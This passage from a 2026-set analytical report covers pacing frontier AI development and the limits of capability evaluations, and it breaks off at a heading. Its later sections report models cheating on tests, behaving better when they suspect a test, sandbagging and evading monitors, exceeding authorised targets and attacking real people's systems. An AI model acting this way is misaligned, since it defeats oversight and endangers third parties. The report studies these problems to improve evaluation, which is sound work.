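- Some safety work takes calendar time that money cannot shorten.
- Evidence about one model is a poor guide to the next, so evaluators have to repeat much of the work.
- At the present rate, the gap between what models can do and what anyone has properly tested therefore keeps growing.

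METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time fits the claim about growth. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which supports him.

Money shortens work that people or agents can divide among themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that, while its next training run was on hold, Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But a trial of whether AI helps novices learn a laboratory procedure takes as long as the novices need to learn it, however many participants it has. If an agent needs two weeks for a task, testing it on that task takes two weeks, and retesting after a fix takes another two.

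Some evidence carries over between models better than other evidence. IT之家 lists Anthropic's automated misalignment scores for four recent models, which fall steadily from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which Kaplan cautions complicates the picture, but an evaluator might still be able to extend the trend to the next model. Monitoring carries over less well. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked, so a monitor that worked on those models may miss more.

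Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents. Studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. But if models change as much by 2028 as they have since 2023, some of what researchers learn during a slowdown will not apply to the 2028 models.

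If horizons double every four months, they grow by 55% during each 11-week review, the length of METR's review at Anthropic. That percentage rises only if testing takes longer or progress speeds up. If horizons doubled every two months, for example, they would grow by 140% during a review of that length. The gap measured in hours widens even when progress is steady, but the argument is stronger if progress is accelerating, because the gap then grows in relative terms too.

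The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that testing methods had not kept pace with capability. Bengio and colleagues base this on the evaluation gap, contamination, and models that exploit loopholes in tests or recognise when they are being tested. This evidence mainly shows that tests have become less trustworthy, and only indirectly that evaluators lack time. A slowdown would help if evaluators used the extra time to build better tests rather than to run flawed ones for longer.

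### Proposals and commitments in 2026

In July, before Amodei raised the idea, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman (the chief executive) and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body able to slow development.

In his September essay, Amodei gives the acceleration and the Hugging Face incident as his two reasons for slowing development. The incident did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination that includes authoritarian governments. He does not want to halt training. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis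 of Google DeepMind expressed support.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI-driven AI research and pace the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, authorities would pace the frontier by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

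Anthropic's own commitments are smaller. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would make a limit on the speed of AI development easier to enforce, although none of these measures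 is itself such a limit.

Others want development to stop for a time. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as summarised in Semafor's *View*, is a joint US-Chinese pause of a couple of years.

### What companies would measure

In November, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on AI progress, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The length of any slowdown would therefore depend on progress in safety work rather than a date chosen in advance.

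Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but an inadequate basis for a limit, because it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Companies could game such a limit, and might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach an agent to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal.

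Kaplan would instead combine several measures:

- capability scores such as the ECI, taken after all training is complete
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- the amount by which AI speeds up AI research
- checks by auditors working inside the company
- a waiting period before the company uses a new model to develop its successor

The last two are rules rather than measurements, but they address the risk that a company could report the others selectively. Combining measures also makes them harder to game, though it doesn't settle what happens when they disagree. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can measure the frontier at all, but still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

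Another option is to limit computing power, which the AI Futures Project prefers to blocking models at capability thresholds. A cap needs a definition of capabilities research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers one that leaves companies free to spend their remaining computing power on safety. It would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because companies have an incentive to relabel that research.

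### Why a six-week delay postpones so little

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and agents can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have. The training run that starts in January can use those improvements, so it will produce a better model than a November run would have. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, for example, a 42-day delay would set research back by about two and a half days (0.06 × 42).

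Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what Anthropic risks commercially, but it doesn't measure how much time the world gains.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. The other columns show Lifland's medians.

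| Wait before research use | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3½ to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures are uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A company that kept upgrading its research models in small steps outside the rule would lose less time. The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion about the 14-day rule without a simulation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that the feedback loop will take six more generations of Claude to complete, so six 14-day waits would add at most 84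 days.

### Whether rivals would stop

The most common objection is that a company or country that slows down loses its place to another. According to Alberto, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers compete for, also opposes slowing down. But the White House has taken some steps that Amodei supports, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

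ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the objection with estimates of the US lead. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. The leading US companies have around 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to recover about half of that lead through distillation, or training on the outputs of US models. They also benefit from copying methods that US companies have already shown to work.

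If US companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from through distillation, so they would slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers relies on scarce evidence, and US companies have been trying to block the practice. If they succeed, a US slowdown will do less to slow China.

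The size of the US lead over China also limits how long the US can slow down alone. At their present pace, Chinese developers would need about seven months to match today's best public US models, and perhaps a couple of months more to match the models that US companies keep private. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, partly by tightening controls on chips sold to China. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the US is serious about reaching one.

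### The costs of delay and doubts about the danger

Slowing down also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, even a short delay would mean that some people die who could have been cured, and he has to weigh those deaths against a lower risk of catastrophe.

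wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would be hard to reverse. Investment drives short-term progress and depends on momentum, so once investors lost confidence, only slow improvements in chips would remain. This is a stronger objection to a pause of several years than to a waiting period of 60 days. Semafor's article makes the opposite prediction about growth, that today's models could support years of innovation even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies kept building data centres.

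Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, WPXI reports. The rise doesn't clearly show whether investors saw the delay as a serious cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The article treats the essay as one of a long series of exaggerated warnings from AI companies, and notes that Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier and that its products still came out on schedule.

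A commercial motive is a reason to check the warnings, but it doesn't make them false. According to ChinaTalk, Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy, but the employees who signed the July letter were asking for tools that could slow their own employers. A better argument that the danger is overstated would dispute Amodei's forecast about hijacked computers. That forecast depends on agents becoming more capable while staying as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, so it fails if companies correct that behaviour first.

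### Whether the time would go to evaluation

Slowing down helps evaluation only if companies use the time for it. Amodei lists more testing as one use for the time, alongside better operations, alignment and interpretability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The known results of Anthropic's delay so far concern security. Fixing 18,000 security issues is useful, since a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards, but it does not show what the next model can do. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed computing power to other models.

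Outsiders also have little way to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, though the company's stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, had disclosed a delay of more than a month. The 14-day rule still lets Anthropic use a new model for alignment, security and other safety work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Regular figures on computing power would show whether a slowdown had shifted resources to safety, but not whether the tests were any good or whether a company would act on a bad result. Similarly, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier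 Essay* that mandatory testing changes little unless failing has consequences, because the major companies already test their models before release.

### How much delay safety work needs

Lifland's estimate of two or three days is for how much a waiting period would delay dangerous capabilities. Evaluators also need time with each new model before a company relies on it, and a waiting period provides that even if it barely changes when those capabilities arrive. OpenAI took 25 days from its first announcement about Astra to conclude that the model had reached the Critical level, so a 14-day wait would have ended before the assessment did. METR's review of Anthropic took 77 days, which is within Amodei's 60 to 90 days but more than five times Anthropic's present wait.

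Building safeguards takes longer. In the earlier example, a developer started an eight-month safeguard project only when its models were at half the dangerous level, and finished four months late. To finish on time, it would have had to develop its models at half speed until the safeguards were ready. A 60-day wait might delay superintelligence by four months but a Superhuman AI Researcher by only about two, so it could be too short for a threshold that models reach early.

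Alignment research needs the most time, and nobody knows how much. Gould and Bostock estimate that each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that ratio, gaining the year or two that Amodei hopes for would take a wait of six to twelve months after every new model. The wait would probably have to be even longer, because each day of a 14-day wait postpones it by 2.6 days, which suggests that longer waits gain less per day.

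## How fast tests run out and what replacing them costs

A waiting period gives evaluators more time with each new model, but that extra time is of little use if the model passes every test they have. The two views of evaluation differ first on whether evaluators can make tests harder as fast as models improve.

### The useful life of a test suite

A suite of timed tasks stops working when the best model's time horizon passes the longest horizon the suite can measure. If horizons double every D months, a horizon of H_now grows to H_now × 2^(t ÷ D) after t months. Setting this equal to the longest measurable horizon, H_max, and solving for t gives the time left:

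useful life = D × log₂(H_max ÷ H_now)

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite provides a check on the formula. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 6 hours, half of what Lee gives for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 was 1.4 doublings below the suite's 16-hour limit, so at 4.3 months per doubling, the formula gives about six months until the suite runs out. With METR's faster estimate of a doubling every 89 days since 2024, it gives about four months. METR posted its warning about results above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, about five months after GPT-5.2's release.

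The check is weaker than it looks because it uses the 16-hour limit, a judgment METR made in May. In December, an evaluator would have known only that the longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and the formula gives ten months with that figure. The usable limit was about half the length of the longest tasks because a horizon estimate needs a fair number of tasks that the model fails. Someone planning a new suite should probably assume that its usable limit will also be about half the length of its longest tasks, though this is only one case.

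METR enlarged the suite in late January. Just over three months later, its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the new version as "nearly saturated".

### What saturation does to a result

A model's successes put a lower bound on its horizon, and its failures put an upper bound on it. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a LessWrong post, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's tasks, and the best models at the time could reliably do all but about a dozen. With so few failures, METR could say little about how long the horizon might be, so its 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

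At 4.3 months per doubling, that interval spans almost 16 months of progress. For o3, an older model that failed many more of the same tasks, the interval ran from 74 to 201 minutes, or about six months of progress.

When so few tasks matter, each one strongly affects the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20. Becker's starting figure is higher than 12 hours, probably because it predates a March correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

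Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in the estimates, but only for a while. When METR added some in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate.

Marcus objects that METR's tasks have become too easy to measure models only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. At 80%, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 3 hours, so by the same formula a 16-hour limit would have lasted another ten months. Using these higher thresholds would help people who want to know when they can rely on a model, but it is much less useful for safety, because an attacker who can try many times needs only one success.

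### The price of longer tasks

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, a test suite needs tasks about ten times as long to stay useful for another year. A suite that can measure up to 16 hours would have to measure up to 160. If the usable limit is again about half the longest task, some tasks would have to take around 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work.

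Each further doubling of task length keeps a test useful for another 3.6 months but takes twice as much human time as the previous doubling. Going from 160 to 320 hours takes ten times as many hours of work as going from 16 to 32, but adds the same 3.6 months.

METR already times people on a smaller share of its long tasks than it once did. It measured human times for six of the 14 long tasks in its first suite and five of the 31 in its second. If three people each spent 160 hours on one task at $150 an hour, timing that task would cost $72,000, or $24,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Fifty such tasks would cost $3.6 million at the higher rate.

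The LessWrong post gives a similar estimate for shorter tasks. Timing 50 new 32-hour tasks twice each would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, or over $300 an hour. The rate may be this high because specialists are expensive and testers also pay for failed attempts.

These sums are large for a nonprofit but small for an AI company. The $3.6 million is less than 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Calendar time is a harder constraint. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to take on tasks of several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. A 1,600-hour task takes one person 40 weeks, during which horizons would grow about sixfold.

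Evaluators can estimate how long tasks take people instead of timing them. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in METR's human times widened the intervals around time horizons by only 14%. Missing timings therefore added less uncertainty to the results for Opus 4.6 than the shortage of tasks it failed. But if the estimates for the longest tasks were consistently too high or too low, nobody would notice without timing people on at least some of those tasks.

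Longer tasks also may not be much harder than shorter ones. Cotra points out that a team can split a month-long software project into parts, while a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide. If most long projects are made up of shorter ones, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would remove the length that comes from adding up separate jobs.

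Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch at the short end of METR's suite. According to the formula, increasing task length from 3 minutes to 30 adds 3.3 doublings to a suite's life, but in practice it adds much less. Nobody knows whether there is another such stretch between 30 hours and 300.

In March, Cotra doubted that METR could create enough new tasks to measure horizons through the end of 2026. METR did publish results from a new suite on 20 November, but Kinniment and colleagues warned in the post's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This was 28 weeks after the warning about the old suite, long enough for horizons to grow about 3.5-fold at the November rate. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to rate.

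Running a finished suite is much quicker than building one. METR first sets up access to the model and adjusts its scaffolding on a small separate group of tasks. It then launches about 1,000 runs. These would take a day if nothing broke, but METR often has to restart them because the infrastructure fails or a task needs fixing. Including the review for cheating, the process takes at least one to two weeks, during which horizons grow by 5% to 9%.

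Longer tasks will also slow testing. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, one run of a 160-hour task takes 40 hours. METR already skips some models, partly because its capacity is limited. In May it had no published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### How long other benchmarks have lasted

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, which can happen well below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multi-subject exam, contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. The best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee notes that differences that small could be due to chance.

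The table compares MMLU with three later benchmarks. The scores for MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder exam by some of MMLU's creators, come from Lee. Those for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year*, and those for Cybench come from the survey of forecasts for 2025.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between them |
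|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | about 3 years |
| GPQA Diamond | 35% (July 2023) | 87% (July 2025) | 2 years |
| Cybench | 35% (end of 2024) | 82% (end of 2025) | 1 year |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) | just over 1 year |

Scores on Cybench rose in one year by about as much as scores on MMLU rose in three. Newer benchmarks also cost more. GPQA cost about $100,000 to create, and scores on its Diamond set rose from 35% to 87% in two years. Timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost about $1 million and would at most double the longest task length METR could previously measure, which is equivalent to about four months of AI progress.

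Benchmarks last longer if they start with harder questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making a benchmark hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when it comes out. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and with capability rising steadily, a benchmark where the best score starts at 0.1% takes about twice as long to reach 90% as one that starts at 10%, and 11 times as long as one that starts at 80%.

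Ofir Press, who created the software benchmark SWE-bench, goes further and suggests questions so hard that a model three times as good as today's would still score zero. Such a benchmark would last, but at first it would not distinguish between models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. In a safety test, repeated zeros would hide progress towards the dangerous ability. METR avoids this by mixing easy and hard tasks, which is also why its suite is so expensive to extend.

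### Tests of dangerous abilities

A test of a dangerous ability only has to stay hard until a model reaches the danger level, since passing it indicates that the model has reached that level. Evaluators could therefore concentrate on a few tests set there. But the developer then has to treat a model that passes as dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra, or find a harder test that shows it is not.

Making a cybersecurity test harder can require buying unpublished software flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that someone asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws of this kind. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Twenty would cost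 $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value as a test once the software's maker found and fixed it.

One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money but turn a contained test into a search through other people's systems.

Existing security tests are becoming less useful. Models score so well on routine ones that Cisco built its own benchmark for its security models. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, said that if every model scores 95%, developers may be training on the benchmark. A high score would then be poor evidence of what a model can do against an unfamiliar target.

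By 2025, some developers' tests could no longer rule out that their models posed a biological danger. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they might help someone create biological weapons. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Trials that measure how much a model helps real people would provide better evidence, but one such study took months, and developers may release newer models in that time.

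Anthropic ran out of tests for automated research in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached the top of the evaluations the company had used to rule out a dangerous level of this ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no. The researchers knew the work well, but outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's survey of its own staff.

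The LessWrong post predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities by mid-2027. On METR's kind of test, the 79-hour horizon projected earlier for December 2026 would grow to about 250 hours by June 2027, or six weeks of full-time work. A suite built in 2026 would have to measure horizons longer than that to prove the prediction wrong.

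### Tests without a ceiling

Some evaluators are trying tests that have no maximum score, including tests built from open research problems. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath includes a set of these problems, and a project called First Proof collects others and gives them to AI systems. The problems already exist, so nobody has to invent them or pay people to solve them first.

Solving an unsolved problem proves that a model has the ability, but we learn little if it fails, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Evaluators can also use each problem only once, because later models may have seen the solution in training. A reader of the LessWrong post suggests giving each new batch to several models at once, which would show how much the latest one has improved. Another reader objects that proving theorems resembles chess or Go, where computers can beat people and still be far from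 human ability in other areas.

METR's expenditure horizon compares the costs of AI and human work instead. Such a test can use any problem that leaves room for improvement, and it shows small gains that a pass mark would miss. But runs are expensive, and small gains are hard to tell from chance. The Decoder reports that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the NanoGPT speedrun was random noise.

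The human side of the comparison is already very uncertain, and it will become harder to measure as volunteers use AI for their own entries. The expenditure horizon will also be impossible to measure once an AI is better value than a person at every budget, because there will be no break-even point.

Readers of the post also suggested testing models on real work that someone needs done anyway. The test costs less because the result is useful, and it includes the messiness of real work. But a company has no reason to pay for the same job again when the next model arrives, and if it uses a different job, it cannot tell how much of the change in results comes from the model.

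## Whether test results still show what a model can and would do

Even a test hard enough for the best models can give misleading results. A model that cheats looks more capable than it is, and one that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, under terms that let OpenAI review the write-up before publication. It detected more cheating than it had from any other public model with the same scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

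| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |
| Nothing (METR drops them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. The upper bound of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work.

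Each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats can bias the estimate of its ability. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, which is too low if the model could have solved some of those four tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives 80%, which is too high because the test isn't meant to measure the ability to find its faults. Excluding the four runs gives four out of six, or 67%, which is correct only if the model would have solved the excluded tasks honestly as often as the others. Models probably cheat more on tasks they can't solve, in which case 67% is too high.

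Dropping runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the 16 hours the suite can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It added that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but METR partly assumed that the model was on trend, and evaluators most need a test when a model has jumped ahead of the trend.

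### How common cheating is

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a search for cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tests. The study covered five leading models with 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI used an AI monitor to check the record of every run and found that all five models had tried to cheat. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on how often it cheats. The measured rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

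Asking the models about their own cheating was a poor check. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not discuss it. AISI's staff therefore also read transcripts before publishing a capability result. To AISI's knowledge, no cheating has inflated its published results, but the extra checking delays publication.

The newest models cheat much less, at least on one benchmark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates at the high end, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

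If a model cheats in under 1% of runs, METR's three rules produce nearly the same time horizon, so the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol may not recur with the models that cheat least. But even a rate of 0.8% adds up for an agent that has many chances to cheat in a day.

Two tests of whether models stay within their instructions ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra completed an attack on a third party outside the task's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were substantially less frequent when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

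OpenAI may have corrected the specific fault it saw in July without making Astra more careful in general. Astra may also have detected that OpenAI was testing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that knows it is being tested will usually still try to pass a capability test, whereas a propensity test is meant to show how the model acts when it believes the consequences are real, and a model that has recognised the test no longer believes that. Similarly, students who know a teacher is watching can still show how much algebra they know, but not whether they would copy from a neighbour when unwatched.

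Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test. In the table, AISI's result for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), and OpenAI's study of six models comes from Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Forkast reports the figure from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The robot results are from *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots.

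| Models | Setting | Runs with signs of suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | A pre-release test | 96% |
| Six models in OpenAI's study | One particular test | 57% to 83.7% |
| Six models in OpenAI's study | Real use of the coding agent Codex | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Several models | Hazardous robot tasks, a single request | 19% |
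| Several models | Hazardous robot tasks, step-by-step control | 6% |

The models in OpenAI's study suspected a test much more often when they were in one, so they can partly tell tests from real tasks. They also make mistakes, and one suspected a test in almost a quarter of real tasks. The low robot figures may be misleading because most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the GPT models rarely showed their reasoning.

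These counts miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned that the model might have become worse at recognising tests or might have stopped mentioning them. There is some evidence that models can recognise tests without writing so. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6. The trend in written suspicion has since reversed at OpenAI. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

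Models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test. In the robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If it suspected every test but never suspected one in real use, a tester would report 24% when the true rate was 39%. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the scenes that look most like tests may also contain the most obvious dangers.

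Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In one robot episode, a model reasoned that the correct response to a test might be to refuse, then guessed that the testers wanted the action done, and carried it out. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the belief that a test is about capabilities, and recommends that evaluators report what kind of test a model thinks it is in, not just how often it suspects one. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they would be graded followed warnings less often in tests than in similar real work.

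Models can mistake real people for part of a test, too. In August 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project that belonged to real people, though they caused no real-world harm. In follow-up experiments described in the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning". So when a model writes that it suspects a test, it may be making an excuse rather than stating a belief, which makes the figures in the table harder to interpret.

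### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness becomes a problem for capability tests if a model uses it to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer who misses sandbagging may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, whereas missing cheating, which raises scores, may lead a developer to add safeguards too early.

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. By September 2026, such underperformance had become harder to detect. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried to do this covertly,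 "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra already holds back on safety tasks it doesn't like.

Zvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because its scores on high-level biology tests fell slightly, but no one has shown that it does this. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Ordinary noise in the tests could produce the same disagreement.

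One way to check whether a model is holding back on a task is to train it further on that task. A model that was holding back should improve much faster than one that lacks the ability, unless it can also resist the training. The method needs tasks with known answers, so it is less useful for the open-ended safety research that worries Williams.

### Why evaluators read a model's reasoning

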